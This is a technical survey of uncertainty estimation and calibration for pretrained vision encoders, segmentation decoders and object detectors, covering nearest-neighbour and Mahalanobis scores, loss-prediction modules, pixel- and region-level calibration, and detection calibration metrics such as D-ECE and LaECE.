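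A nearest-neighbour score uses the distance from z to a nearby training example, such as the closest or the tenth closest. Density-aware calibration uses such distances to set its temperatures. Unlike the Mahalanobis score, a nearest-neighbour score doesn't assume that each class forms a single bell-shaped cloud, but it requires storing the training representations. For a ViT-Base on ImageNet, that is over 900 million numbers, compared with about 1.4 million for the Mahalanobis score.

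Tran and colleagues tested how well different scores separate CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images, which look similar but belong to different classes. All values are AUROC.

| Model | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plex, pretrained on JFT, not fine-tuned | – | 0.690 | 0.821 |
| Plex, pretrained on ImageNet, not fine-tuned | – | 0.902 | 0.915 |
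| Plain ViT, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | 0.929 | 0.982 | 0.965 |
| Plex, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.980 |

The first two rows show that distances to class averages can work before any fine-tuning, although computing those averages still requires labelled CIFAR-100 images. ImageNet was the better pretraining dataset here even though JFT is far larger, probably because ImageNet's content is closer to CIFAR's.

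After fine-tuning, the choice of score mattered more than the choice of model. With maximum softmax probability as the score, Plex's AUROC was 0.025 higher than the plain model's, but switching the plain model to the Mahalanobis score raised its AUROC by 0.053. Plex had almost no advantage over the plain model when both used the Mahalanobis score. Tran and colleagues didn't try that score on ImageNet because computing distances to 1,000 classes would have taken too long.

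### Testing an uncertainty score on new classes

These distances measure how unfamiliar an input is, but a developer who applies an encoder to a new task already expects every image to be unfamiliar. It is more useful to know which images the encoder will represent badly. Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark to test this in *URL* (Uncertainty-aware Representation Learning).

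A classifier trained on ImageNet has no output for a bird species it has never seen, so ordinary accuracy can't define an error. The benchmark uses nearest neighbours instead:

1. Train an encoder and an uncertainty score on ImageNet.
2. Compute the representation and the score for every image in a new dataset.
3. Find each image's nearest neighbour in that dataset, and count the representation as correct if the two images have the same class.
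4. Compute the AUROC of the score for separating incorrect representations from correct ones. Kirchhof and colleagues call this R-AUROC.

Suppose 60 of 100 bird photographs have a nearest neighbour of the same species and 40 don't. Pairing each of the 60 with each of the 40 gives 2,400 pairs. If the photograph whose neighbour is a different species has the higher uncertainty in 1,440 of those pairs, the R-AUROC is 0.60.

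Kirchhof and colleagues tested eleven methods, each with a ResNet-50 and a ViT, on photographs of birds, cars and products for sale. The two best methods, loss prediction and MCInfoNCE, had an average R-AUROC of about 0.57 over the two architectures. Loss prediction trains a small network to predict the classifier's loss. MCInfoNCE trains without labels and represents each image as a distribution instead of a point. A ResNet-50 trained on the new classes reached 0.68. An ordinary classifier needed only about two labelled examples per class to match the best transferred scores.

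The representations transferred much better than the uncertainty scores. With the best pretrained ResNet-50, 48% of images had a nearest neighbour from the same class, compared with 54% after training on the new classes.

The quality of a model's uncertainty estimates on ImageNet barely predicted their quality on the new datasets (rank correlation 0.09). The entropy of the ImageNet class probabilities worked reasonably well on ImageNet but transferred poorly. Ensembles also transferred poorly, though they were ten heads on one shared encoder, which limits how much they can disagree. A better predictor was how often a model gave a cropped image a higher uncertainty than the full one, which had a rank correlation of 0.54 with R-AUROC on the new datasets. This test doesn't depend on the ImageNet classes, because cropping makes any image harder to recognize.

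### An uncertainty module that comes with the encoder

In a follow-up, *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues (2024) turned loss prediction into a module that developers can download with an encoder. The module is a small network u that predicts the classifier's loss on each image from z, without seeing the label, so it must learn what hard images have in common.

The original version trained everything together by minimizing

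classification loss + (u(z) − classification loss)²,

where the classification loss inside the brackets counts as a fixed target. The trouble is that both terms change the encoder. The second term pulls z towards whatever makes the loss easy to predict, which can make the classes harder to tell apart. Kirchhof and colleagues found that the two goals conflicted, so that training had to stop early to protect accuracy.

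They solve this by stopping the gradient of the second term before it reaches the encoder, so only the module learns from it. Developers can then train the module on an encoder that is already trained, and can compute all the representations once and store them, which makes training up to 180 times faster. For a ViT-Large, training took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor instead of 18 days.

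The new version also predicts only which of two images has the higher loss. If image 1 has the higher loss, the training objective for the pair is

max(0, 0.1 − (u(z₁) − u(z₂))),

which is zero once the first score exceeds the second by at least 0.1. This frees the score from the scale of the ImageNet loss, which would mean little on a task with a different number of classes. But it also means that the score isn't a probability. It can rank images by difficulty, and developers need labelled data from the new task to turn it into a calibrated confidence.

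Kirchhof and colleagues trained the module on the full ImageNet collection and tested it on twelve other datasets. They compared it with the entropy of the encoder's original classifier, which has about 21,000 classes. The table shows R-AUROC for a ViT-Base on some of the datasets and the average over all twelve.

| Test images | Pretrained module | Classifier entropy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (pretraining data) | 0.791 | 0.798 |
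| Everyday objects | 0.758 | 0.808 |
| Cat and dog breeds | 0.740 | 0.724 |
| Textures | 0.649 | 0.610 |
| Bird species | 0.626 | 0.608 |
| Products for sale | 0.607 | 0.591 |
| Car models | 0.589 | 0.554 |
| House numbers | 0.495 | 0.524 |
| Average of the twelve new datasets | 0.652 | 0.648 |

The module beat chance on eleven of the twelve datasets. It did best on images like those in ImageNet and failed on house numbers, where the task is to read a digit.

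On average, though, the module was hardly better than classifier entropy, which had transferred poorly in the earlier benchmark. Entropy probably transferred better here because the earlier classifiers had only 1,000 classes. With 21,000, many "new" images show something that the classifier has a class for. Much of the transfer may therefore come from the breadth of the pretraining data, and the module's main advantage is that it is far smaller than a head with 17 million parameters.

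The score is useful in practice even at this level. In a search for the most similar pet photograph, 22.8% of the results showed the wrong breed. Refusing the most uncertain 10% of queries lowered this to 19.6%, and also removing the most uncertain 10% of images from the database lowered it to 16.3%. Neither step required labels for the new images.

### Ambiguity, but not unfamiliarity

Three tests suggest that the module measures ambiguity in the image, a form of data uncertainty:

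- Its score was usually higher for ImageNet photographs to which annotators had given several labels or none, with an AUROC of 0.701.
- Blurring an image, covering parts of it, adding noise or zooming in raised the score, and stronger changes raised it more.
- The scores of ImageNet images and of images from new datasets were almost impossible to tell apart, with an AUROC of 0.503.

Kirchhof and colleagues conclude from the third test that the score does not reflect model uncertainty. They see this as an advantage, because if unfamiliarity raised the score, every image in a new task would look uncertain and differences between images would be harder to see.

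The third test is weaker than it seems, because photographs of products for sale may be less familiar to the encoder than ImageNet photographs but also clearer, and the two effects could cancel out. But the earlier benchmark supports the conclusion, since loss prediction was also among the weaker methods there for telling ImageNet images from those in new datasets, while class entropy did well. Representations of unfamiliar images tend to be shorter vectors, which a linear head turns into nearly uniform probabilities. Class entropy therefore rises on unfamiliar images without any training for that purpose.

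The drawback is that a developer without labels for the new task would have no way to tell from the module's scores whether they still worked. On house numbers, the module produced scores as usual, but they were no better than random.

Which kind of score is better depends on the inputs the system will receive. When the benchmark mixed ImageNet images equally with images from a new dataset, class entropy and similar scores generally did best, because most errors were on the new images and it helped to flag them all. If a system receives only inputs from the new task, only the ordering within that task matters. Since a Mahalanobis score and a loss-prediction module can both use the same z, a developer could use the Mahalanobis score to check for unfamiliar inputs and the loss-prediction module to rank the rest.

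### Satellite images and vision-language models

Kondylatos, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of Representation Uncertainty in Earth Observation*, tested the same kind of module on satellite and aerial images. They trained ViTs of four sizes on either BigEarthNet (European satellite images at 10 metres per pixel) or Flair (French aerial images at 20 centimetres per pixel). They added an uncertainty module to each ViT and compared these modules with the modules pretrained on ImageNet.

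The new tasks included mapping tree species in Chile and New Zealand and finding debris at sea. Images in these tasks contain several classes at once, so Kondylatos and colleagues had to redefine what counts as a correct representation. One measure is the share of the nearest neighbour's classes that also appear in the image. In another, for tasks with a label on every pixel, they divide both images into a grid and check whether the most common class in each cell is the same.

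The uncertainty modules pretrained on ImageNet gave unreliable scores on these images, while those pretrained on satellite or aerial images gave reliable scores for new places and tasks. The encoders' representations transferred about equally well in both cases, so Kondylatos and colleagues attribute the whole difference to the uncertainty modules.

Transfer was best when each pixel covered a similar area in the old and new images. The number of labels per image may also have mattered, because the ImageNet modules learned from images with one label each, while the other modules and the tests used images with several.

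The scores also agreed with the errors of models trained for the new tasks. Kondylatos and colleagues removed images step by step, starting with those with the highest pretrained uncertainty. The trained model's average loss on the remaining images consistently fell when the module came from a suitable domain.

For vision-language models, the closest equivalent to a loss-prediction module is Khanmohammadi and colleagues' probe, which remained useful on question sets outside its training data. In BayesVLM, the Bayesian method for CLIP, the variance can rise when a new image is unlike the image–text pairs used to estimate it. BayesVLM also produces calibrated probabilities instead of only a ranking.

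## Does an encoder's calibration carry over to a segmentation decoder?

It isn't yet known whether an encoder that is well calibrated with a classification head is also well calibrated with a segmentation decoder. Lehmann and colleagues come closest because they tested the same frozen encoders with both, but they didn't compare the two calibration rankings. Another experiment suggests that the choice of decoder can affect calibration more than the choice of encoder. Even if the probability for every pixel is reliable, multiplying these probabilities can give a badly wrong probability for a whole region.

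### From image features to pixel probabilities

Lehmann and colleagues' decoder is a small feature pyramid network. It takes the outputs of four encoder layers and converts them to the same number of channels. Starting with the coarsest map, it enlarges each map and adds it to the next finer one. It then refines the merged maps with small convolutions, stacks them, and computes one logit per class at every position. It enlarges the logits to the size of the image, and a softmax turns them into probabilities.

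Segmentation decoders vary widely in size. The simplest is a linear layer applied to each image patch, while *DINOv3* (2025) combines a frozen encoder with a decoder of 927 million parameters, nearly three times as many as a whole ViT-Large.

Pixel-level ECE is ordinary ECE computed with every pixel as a separate prediction. Since most pixels are easy, it can hide poor calibration at the edges of objects. Suppose 95% of pixels have confidence and accuracy of 0.99, while the 5% near edges have confidence of 0.90 and accuracy of 0.60. The ECE is then only 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015.

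In *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026) therefore also report average calibration error, which weights all non-empty bins equally and would be 0.15 in this example. A third measure, boundary-aware ECE, accounts for each pixel's distance from the true edge.

### The same encoders with a head and a decoder

Lehmann and colleagues tested eight encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven pretrained on ordinary photographs, and a baseline with random filters. They used four classification datasets and five segmentation datasets, which cover clouds, land cover, farm fields and buildings. They then corrupted the test images with simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five severities.

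The table shows the classification results, with the corrupted images at severity 3.

| Encoders | Accuracy, clean | ECE, clean | ECE, cloud | ECE, noise | ECE, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite-pretrained | 0.847 | 0.034 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| General | 0.839 | 0.038 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Random filters | 0.739 | 0.039 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.17 |

On clean images, the two pretrained groups have nearly the same ECE, and even the random filters have a similar one. Under corruption, almost every model becomes overconfident. The satellite-pretrained encoders have the higher average ECE for all 15 combinations of corruption and severity.

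The calibration ranking on clean images barely predicts the ranking under cloud. Kendall's τ between the clean and corrupted ECE rankings is 0.07 at severity 3 and 0.04 at severity 5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Swin-Tiny, for example, has the highest ECE on clean images, 0.064, but the lowest under cloud at severity 3, 0.09. It is probably underconfident on clean images, since temperature scaling fitted on them makes its calibration under cloud worse. The accuracy ranking is more stable, with a τ of 0.39 at severity 3.

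The clean ranking may also be unreliable. Three of the four classification test sets have only about 1,000 images, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured ECE of roughly 0.02 by chance, and the encoders' clean ECEs range only from 0.020 to 0.064. The rankings at cloud severities 3 and 5, where the encoders differ much more, agree well with each other (τ = 0.72).

For segmentation, Lehmann and colleagues left out the random filters. They also left out simulated cloud, because the task in one dataset is to find real clouds. Under sensor noise, τ between the clean and corrupted pixel-level ECE rankings was about 0.57 at severity 1 and near zero from severity 2 onwards. It fell almost as far for the accuracy rankings. Accuracy here is mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes.

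Reducing the training data also changed the rankings. When Lehmann and colleagues compared training on 1% of the data with training on 75%, τ between the two ECE rankings was 0.28 in classification and −0.33 in segmentation. A team training a segmentation model with few labels therefore can't rely on a calibration ranking of models trained with many labels.

These results show that encoders' calibration rankings are unstable in both classification and segmentation, but they don't show whether the two rankings agree. Lehmann and colleagues give each encoder's pixel-level ECE only in a plot. The classification and segmentation datasets also differ, so a comparison couldn't separate the effect of the decoder from that of the data.

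One difference between satellite-pretrained and general encoders does seem to carry over to segmentation. From clean images to the strongest motion blur, pixel-level ECE grew by an average factor of 4.8 for satellite-pretrained encoders and 3.5 for general ones. Under noise, the factors were 8.3 and 7.3, but this difference is small compared with the variation within each group.

Individual encoders may not follow the same pattern. In classification, the satellite encoder Panopticon had the lowest ECE in its group under motion blur at severity 4. In segmentation, the strongest blur multiplied its pixel-level ECE by 5.3, the second-largest increase of all 15 encoders. This is only weak evidence, because an encoder with a low ECE on clean images can have a large relative increase and still be better calibrated than the others under blur.

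### Representations that barely move

Lehmann and colleagues looked for an explanation in how corruption changes the encoders' representations. They compared clean and corrupted images with centered kernel alignment:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Each row of X is the representation of a clean image, and the same row of Y is the representation of its corrupted version. Every column of X and Y is shifted to have a mean of zero. The bars denote a matrix's size, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. CKA is 1 if the representations keep the same arrangement relative to one another, even if they all rotate or change scale together.

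In the classification experiments, representations changed less in satellite-pretrained encoders than in general ones (average last-layer CKA was about 0.82, compared with 0.61), although accuracy fell at least as much. The head's confidence was also less sensitive to how far an image's representation moved, with a correlation of −0.07 for satellite-pretrained encoders and −0.17 for general ones.

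This suggests a possible mechanism. If the representation hardly changes when the image gets worse, the head receives little information that would lower its confidence. Consistent with this, ECE tended to increase more for encoders with a higher CKA. The correlation was positive for all 15 combinations of corruption and severity (median 0.39) and statistically significant for six.

The evidence is only correlational, and the 15 results aren't independent because they come from the same encoders. The two groups also differ in architecture, size and training recipe. For instance, general encoders are often pretrained on blurred or recoloured images, which might teach them to respond to such changes. Panopticon is an exception to the proposed mechanism because it makes the fewest overconfident errors despite a high CKA of 0.79. Lehmann and colleagues didn't repeat this analysis for segmentation,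 where the decoder also uses earlier layers that may react differently.

They also tried three ways to improve calibration, but only for classification. At cloud severity 3, temperature scaling left the average ECE of satellite-pretrained encoders almost unchanged (0.400 before and 0.403 after). Ensembles of five linear heads lowered average ECE by about 0.04 for satellite-pretrained encoders and by less than 0.01 for general encoders. Gaussian-process heads roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but did worse than linear heads on clean images. Refusing to answer the least confident 10% of cases stopped helping as corruption became severe, because many of the errors had high confidence.

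### Changing the decoder

In *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge*, Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman (2024) compared two models that started from the same pretrained encoder but used different decoders. They fine-tuned each model on Cityscapes, a dataset of German street scenes, and tested it on street images with bad weather, lens flare, unfamiliar objects and other changes. The error AUROC in the table measures how well confidence separates correct pixels from wrong ones. The OOD score combines three measures of how well low confidence identifies unfamiliar objects.

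| Encoder | Decoder | mIoU | ECE | Error AUROC | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III Small | linear | 44.9 | 0.017 | 89.2 | 47.6 |
| DINOv2 Small | linear | 66.5 | 0.025 | 91.8 | 70.6 |
| DINOv2 Base | linear | 71.7 | 0.021 | 92.3 | 81.4 |
| DINOv2 Large | linear | 75.9 | 0.017 | 92.3 | 84.8 |
| DINOv2 Giant | linear | 77.6 | 0.018 | 92.3 | 83.4 |
| DINOv2 Giant | Mask2Former | 78.2 | 0.050 | 87.9 | 92.1 |

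With the linear decoder, ECE ranges only from 0.017 to 0.025 across encoders that differ greatly in accuracy. Switching the largest encoder to Mask2Former, a more complex decoder, raises ECE from 0.018 to 0.050 while slightly improving accuracy. The switch also makes confidence less useful for finding wrong pixels but more useful for detecting unfamiliar objects.

Kerssies and colleagues leave the cause open, but the way Mask2Former computes confidence offers a likely explanation. It proposes a set of masks, each with a score between 0 and 1 for every pixel and a set of class probabilities for the mask as a whole. A pixel's score for class c is

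Σ (mask score at the pixel) × (probability that the mask has class c),

summed over all masks. If one mask covers a pixel with a score of 0.9 and is a car with probability 0.9, the pixel's car score is 0.81. Training supervises the masks and their classes separately, so nothing directly makes 0.81 match the share of such pixels that are cars. The scores don't have to add up to 1 either. This can help with unfamiliar objects, because if no mask covers a pixel, all its class scores are near zero. A softmax over 19 classes must give at least one of them a probability of 1/19 or more.

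This comparison has only one pair of models that share an encoder, and fine-tuning could have changed the encoder differently for each decoder. Still, it shows that good calibration with a simple decoder doesn't guarantee it with a complex one.

### Uncertainty methods on Segment Anything encoders

Segment Anything (SAM) is a family of models that outline whatever object a user indicates, for example with a click or a box. Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, took the encoder of SAM2, its second version, and fine-tuned it with a new decoder. They compared four methods:

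- Test-time augmentation averages predictions for flipped and rescaled copies of the image.
- Monte Carlo dropout averages ten runs with random parts of the decoder switched off.
- The decoder ensemble averages ten decoders on one shared encoder.
- Evidential learning trains the network to output an amount of evidence for each class, which determines both the probabilities and the uncertainty.

The table shows pixel-level ECE. The first two columns are for street and indoor scenes like those in training. The last two are for street scenes with simulated rain and fog.

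| Method | Streets | Indoors | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.010 | 0.168 | 0.051 | 0.031 |
| Test-time augmentation | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.008 | 0.075 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.013 | 0.132 | 0.053 | 0.057 |
| Ten decoders | 0.007 | 0.112 | 0.071 | 0.048 |
| Evidential learning | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.143 |

No method is best calibrated in every condition. Test-time augmentation has the lowest ECE in rain, but in fog its ECE is more than twice that of the single model. The ten decoders improve calibration on familiar images but worsen it in rain and fog. Ensembles did improve calibration under shift in Roschewitz and colleagues' classification study, but their members could have different encoders. The ten decoders share one encoder, which may pass the same misleading features to all of them.

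The ensemble was still better at flagging errors. On ordinary street scenes, 92% of wrong pixels had an uncertainty above the image's median, compared with 76% for the single model. In fog, the figures were 89% and 80%. But the ensemble reduced mIoU on ordinary street scenes from 76.6% to 74.4%, perhaps because each training batch updated only one of the ten decoders.

In *Towards Integrating Uncertainty for Domain-Agnostic Segmentation*, Brouwers, Xing and Timans (2025) used a frozen SAM2 encoder to test whether uncertainty scores work on difficult images such as shadows, camouflaged animals, glass objects and medical scans. They fitted a last-layer Laplace approximation on SAM's original training images, then used it unchanged on eight other datasets. Its uncertainty scores correlated better with pixel errors than those from the other three methods: test-time augmentation, slightly moved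 input boxes, and a network trained to predict variance.

Some of this correlation follows from the definitions. Brouwers and colleagues define a pixel's error as the distance between its predicted probability and the true value, 0 or 1. They measure uncertainty as entropy for every method except the variance network. A predicted probability of 0.5 has the highest possible entropy, and its error is 0.5 whether the true value is 0 or 1.

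SAM2 then segmented the images again with the uncertainty map as input. On one shadow dataset, this raised mIoU from 65.7% to 67.7%, but a constant map gave 67.9%. The improvement therefore came from averaging the Laplace approximation's predictions, not from the map's information about where the model was uncertain.

SAM also has a kind of uncertainty that ordinary classifiers lack, because a click on a shirt could refer to the shirt or to the person wearing it. *UncertainSAM* (Kaiser, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2025) trains a small add-on that distinguishes uncertainty caused by unclear prompts, by ambiguous images and by the model's limitations.

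### Recalibrating pixels

As in classification, temperature scaling doesn't change the predicted classes, but more flexible corrections can. When Kirscher and colleagues fitted such corrections on 50 images, these changes made the masks less accurate. This happened partly because the corrections minimize NLL, whereas the networks were also trained to maximize overlap between the predicted and true areas. They avoid this by fitting a separate correction for each predicted class and constraining it to keep the same top class. They tested convolutional networks rather than pretrained transformers, but the constraint applies to any decoder that outputs class logits.

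Calibration is sometimes meant to change the mask. *TAG* (2026) freezes SAM3, the third version of Segment Anything, and studies its presence scores, which estimate whether a class appears in the image. Fitting one scale and one offset per class to these scores improved the segmentation.

Measuring calibration on pixels also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels. If they were independent and 80% were correct, the standard error of the measured accuracy would be about 0.2 points. If they came in blocks of 100 that were always right or wrong together, there would be only about 500 independent results, and the standard error would be 1.8 points.

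Viti and Holler (2026), in *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation*, developed a recalibration method that accounts for this. It sorts pixels into bins by raw confidence and replaces the confidence in each bin with the observed frequency of the label. They then prove a limit on how far that frequency is likely to be from the true one. The limit depends on

S = (1/n²) Σ qᵢRᵢ²,

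where n is the number of pixels in the bin, qᵢ is the largest possible variance of pixel i's label once the earlier pixels are known, and Rᵢ is the pixel's total influence on itself and later pixels. If the pixels are independent, every Rᵢ is 1. Stronger dependence increases Rᵢ and weakens the guarantee. The method can still give tight guarantees with 50 images, but they apply to the probabilities of single pixels.

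### Why calibrated pixels don't give calibrated regions

A self-driving car must determine whether a whole stretch of road is free. Suppose a region has 100 pixels, each with a calibrated probability of 0.99 of being road. If errors are independent, the probability that the whole region is road is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If the pixels are always right or wrong together, it is 0.99. If they form ten independent blocks, and the pixels within each block are always right or wrong together, it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90.

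The pixel probabilities are calibrated in all three cases, so we can't use them to tell which answer is right. In practice, a decoder that misses part of an obstacle usually misses the neighbouring pixels too, so multiplying the probabilities makes the model underconfident about free regions. Averages aren't affected, because the expected number of non-road pixels is one in every case.

Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, measured the calibration of region probabilities on Cityscapes by drawing random boxes and multiplying the road probabilities of the pixels inside each one. With DeepLabv3+, a convolutional model, ECE rose from 0.059 for single pixels to 0.225 for boxes of 1,000 pixels and 0.267 for boxes of 2,500. With SegFormer, which has a transformer encoder, ECE was 0.076, 0.059 and 0.058 for the same sizes. SegFormer's box probabilities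 were much better calibrated, but it isn't clear whether the encoder is the reason.

Their alternative predicts objects with a marked point process, a statistical model of points that each carry extra information. Here the points are object centres, and the marks are each object's width, height and class. The network outputs an intensity λ for every location, and the probability that a region A contains no centre is

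P(no centre in A) = exp(−∫ λ(x) dx), integrated over A.

If the expected number of centres in a region is 0.05, the probability that it has none is e^(−0.05), or about 0.95. The training loss uses the number and positions of the objects in the whole image, so the network learns about regions directly instead of multiplying separate pixel decisions.

For boxes of 1,000 pixels, this reduced ECE to between 0.002 and 0.003 for all three networks tested. That overstates the improvement, because a box in the middle of a truck counts as free if it doesn't include the truck's centre. Nearly all the boxes are also free. Two standard object detectors had an ECE of 0.99 in the same kind of test, which is only possible if about 99% of the boxes were free. A program that always answered "99% free" would therefore have an ECE close to zero.

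Riedlinger and colleagues also tested calibration on the more useful question of whether any object's bounding box overlaps the region. With SegFormer, the point process had an ECE of 0.074 for 1,000-pixel regions and 0.048 for 5,000-pixel regions. Multiplying pixel probabilities gave 0.059 and 0.063, although this estimated the probability of a slightly different event, that the region was entirely road. With DeepLabv3+, the point process was clearly better for 1,000-pixel regions, with an ECE of 0.084 compared with 0.225 for multiplying pixel probabilities.

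Recalibration helps if the region's size is fixed. Platt scaling, which fits an offset as well as a scale, reduced the ECE of SegFormer's multiplied probabilities from 0.059 to 0.016 for boxes of 1,000 pixels. But doubling a region's size roughly squares the multiplied probability, while the true probability may hardly change, so a correction fitted for one size doesn't suit another, even with the same encoder, decoder and images.

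## How is an object detector's confidence defined and measured?

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds, names the object's class and assigns a confidence to the box and class together. Unlike a classifier, it outputs a varying number of predictions, and its boxes can be partly right. Researchers therefore have to choose what counts as a correct box and which predictions to include before they can measure calibration. The same detector can look well or badly calibrated depending on these choices.

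### How a detection transformer works

DETR (DEtection TRansformer) is the best-known transformer design for detection. Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, describe how it processes an image:

1. A backbone, typically a pretrained convolutional network such as ResNet-50, turns the image into a grid of feature vectors.
2. A transformer encoder updates each vector with information from the rest of the grid.
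3. A transformer decoder takes these vectors together with a fixed number of object queries. A query is a learned vector that starts out the same for every image and ends up as one prediction. DETR has 100 queries, and some later variants have 300 or 900.
4. In each decoder layer, the queries exchange information with one another and collect information from the image features.
5. A small network shared by all queries turns each one into a box and a set of class probabilities, which include a probability for "no object".

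Because most detectors in calibration experiments have a ResNet-50 backbone, the evidence says more about detection decoders than about pretrained vision transformers.

During training, DETR has to work out which query is responsible for which object. It pads the list of true objects with "no object" entries until there is one entry per query. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total cost, where a pair costs little if the predicted class and box fit the object. A query paired with a real object has the loss

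−log p(true class) + box error,

and a query paired with "no object" has the loss

−w · log p(no object),

where w is usually 0.1, so that the many empty queries don't dominate.

Images in COCO, the standard detection dataset, contain about seven objects on average, so about 93 of DETR's 100 queries should predict "no object". Suppose two queries both draw an accurate box around the only dog in a photograph. The matching assigns the dog to one of them, and training pushes the other towards "no object", even though its box is just as good. The second query can therefore have low confidence even when the dog is easy to recognize.

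Older detectors remove duplicate detections in a separate filtering step. Faster R-CNN, a convolutional detector, first proposes regions that might contain objects, then classifies each one. Several regions can produce boxes for the same object, so the filtering step, called non-maximum suppression, keeps only the most confident of any heavily overlapping boxes.

### Detection calibration error

The usual test of a predicted box is its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box, the overlap measure also used for segmentation. If the true box is 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far right, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. The prediction counts as correct if the required IoU is 0.5, but not if it is 0.75.

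*Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (Küppers, Kronenberger et al., 2020) adapted expected calibration error to detectors. Its detection calibration error (D-ECE) uses the same formula but replaces accuracy with precision, the share of detections that have the right class and enough overlap (IoU) with a real object. Raising the required IoU from 0.6 to 0.75 increased Faster R-CNN's D-ECE from 0.192 to 0.325, although its boxes and confidences were the same.

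The full version also sorts detections by the position and size of their boxes. This matters because Küppers and colleagues found larger errors near the edges of images, which is where a pedestrian stepping into the road would first appear. Later papers often use confidence alone, as in this example with 200 detections:

| Detections | Confidence | Correct | Precision | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
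| 20 | 0.80 | 16 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.045 |

The D-ECE is 0.045. Most papers compute it only on detections with a confidence of at least 0.3. Here that leaves only the first row, so the D-ECE falls to zero although the detector hasn't changed.

The sum leaves out missed objects because, as Küppers and colleagues explain, an object the detector missed has no confidence score to compare. If the images contain 40 objects and each correct detection finds a different one, the full set misses 15 and the filtered set misses 24.

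Adding useless detections can also lower the error. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) adds one-pixel boxes with a confidence of zero. These boxes are always wrong, so their zero confidence is perfectly calibrated. Adding 800 of them to the example would cut its D-ECE from 0.045 to 0.009.

### Should confidence reflect the quality of the box?

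D-ECE treats a box that barely passes the overlap test like one that fits exactly. Oksuz and colleagues therefore proposed the localisation-aware calibration error (LaECE), which compares confidence with precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes. They compute it for each class and average over classes. If the 16 correct detections at confidence 0.8 have an average IoU of 0.75, the confidence should be the precision of 0.8 times 0.75, or 0.6. The gap at this confidence is 0 under D-ECE and 0.2 under LaECE.

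*On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) removes the overlap requirement. In its version, LaECE₀, confidence should equal the expected IoU. The paper's example is two detected cars with IoUs of 0.74 and 0.48. With a required IoU of 0.5, the ideal confidences under LaECE are 0.74 and 0, because the second box fails the test. Under LaECE₀ they are 0.74 and 0.48, so the second confidence still shows that a car is roughly there.

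The disadvantage is that confidence is no longer the probability of being right. A confidence of 0.6 could mean that an object is certainly present but the box fits loosely, or that the box would fit exactly but there is a 40% chance that nothing is there. A driver-assistance system might need to react differently in the two cases.

A detector generally can't satisfy both definitions at once. Kuzucu and colleagues adjusted the confidence of Deformable DETR, a widely used DETR variant, to minimize D-ECE. D-ECE fell from 0.128 to 0.009, but LaECE rose from 0.132 to 0.163.

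### The dispute over thresholds and overlap

Kuzucu and colleagues also showed that the ranking of methods can depend on using the conventional confidence threshold of 0.3. Cal-DETR, a version of Deformable DETR trained to be better calibrated, had the lowest D-ECE at 0.3, but ordinary temperature scaling had a lower D-ECE than Cal-DETR at every other threshold they tried. Papers also tend to measure accuracy on the 100 most confident detections in each image but calibration only on those above 0.3, so the two results describe different sets of detections.

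Their solution is to choose a threshold for each detector and class on held-out images, then measure accuracy and calibration on the same detections. They choose the threshold that minimizes the localisation-recall-precision (LRP) error:

LRP = (false detections + missed objects + box errors) / (false detections + missed objects + correct detections)

In the example with 40 objects, if the boxes are perfect, LRP is 190/215 = 0.88 for all 200 detections and 28/44 = 0.64 for the 20 confident ones. A very high threshold would raise LRP again because the detector would miss more objects.

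LaECE₀ still ignores missed objects, so it means little unless LRP is reported with it. Park and colleagues object instead that LRP doesn't consider confidence, so it can't show which model is better calibrated. That is true, but it matters less because Kuzucu and colleagues use LRP only to select detections and measure accuracy.

With these thresholds, nine detectors with ResNet-50 backbones had LaECE₀ values from 0.127 for Deformable DETR to 0.344 for UP-DETR, so detectors with the same type of backbone can differ greatly in calibration. Two of the most accurate detectors had equal average precision, but LaECE₀ was 0.174 for EVA, which has a ViT backbone, and 0.108 for Co-DETR, which has a Swin transformer backbone.

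*Beyond Classification* (2023) also avoids relying on a single overlap requirement, by averaging the error over several. Kuzucu and colleagues point out that this can make confidence meaningless. If every box in a group has an IoU of 0.6, they are all correct at a required IoU of 0.5 and all wrong at 0.75. If their confidence is p, the two errors are 1 − p and p, which average 0.5 whatever p is.

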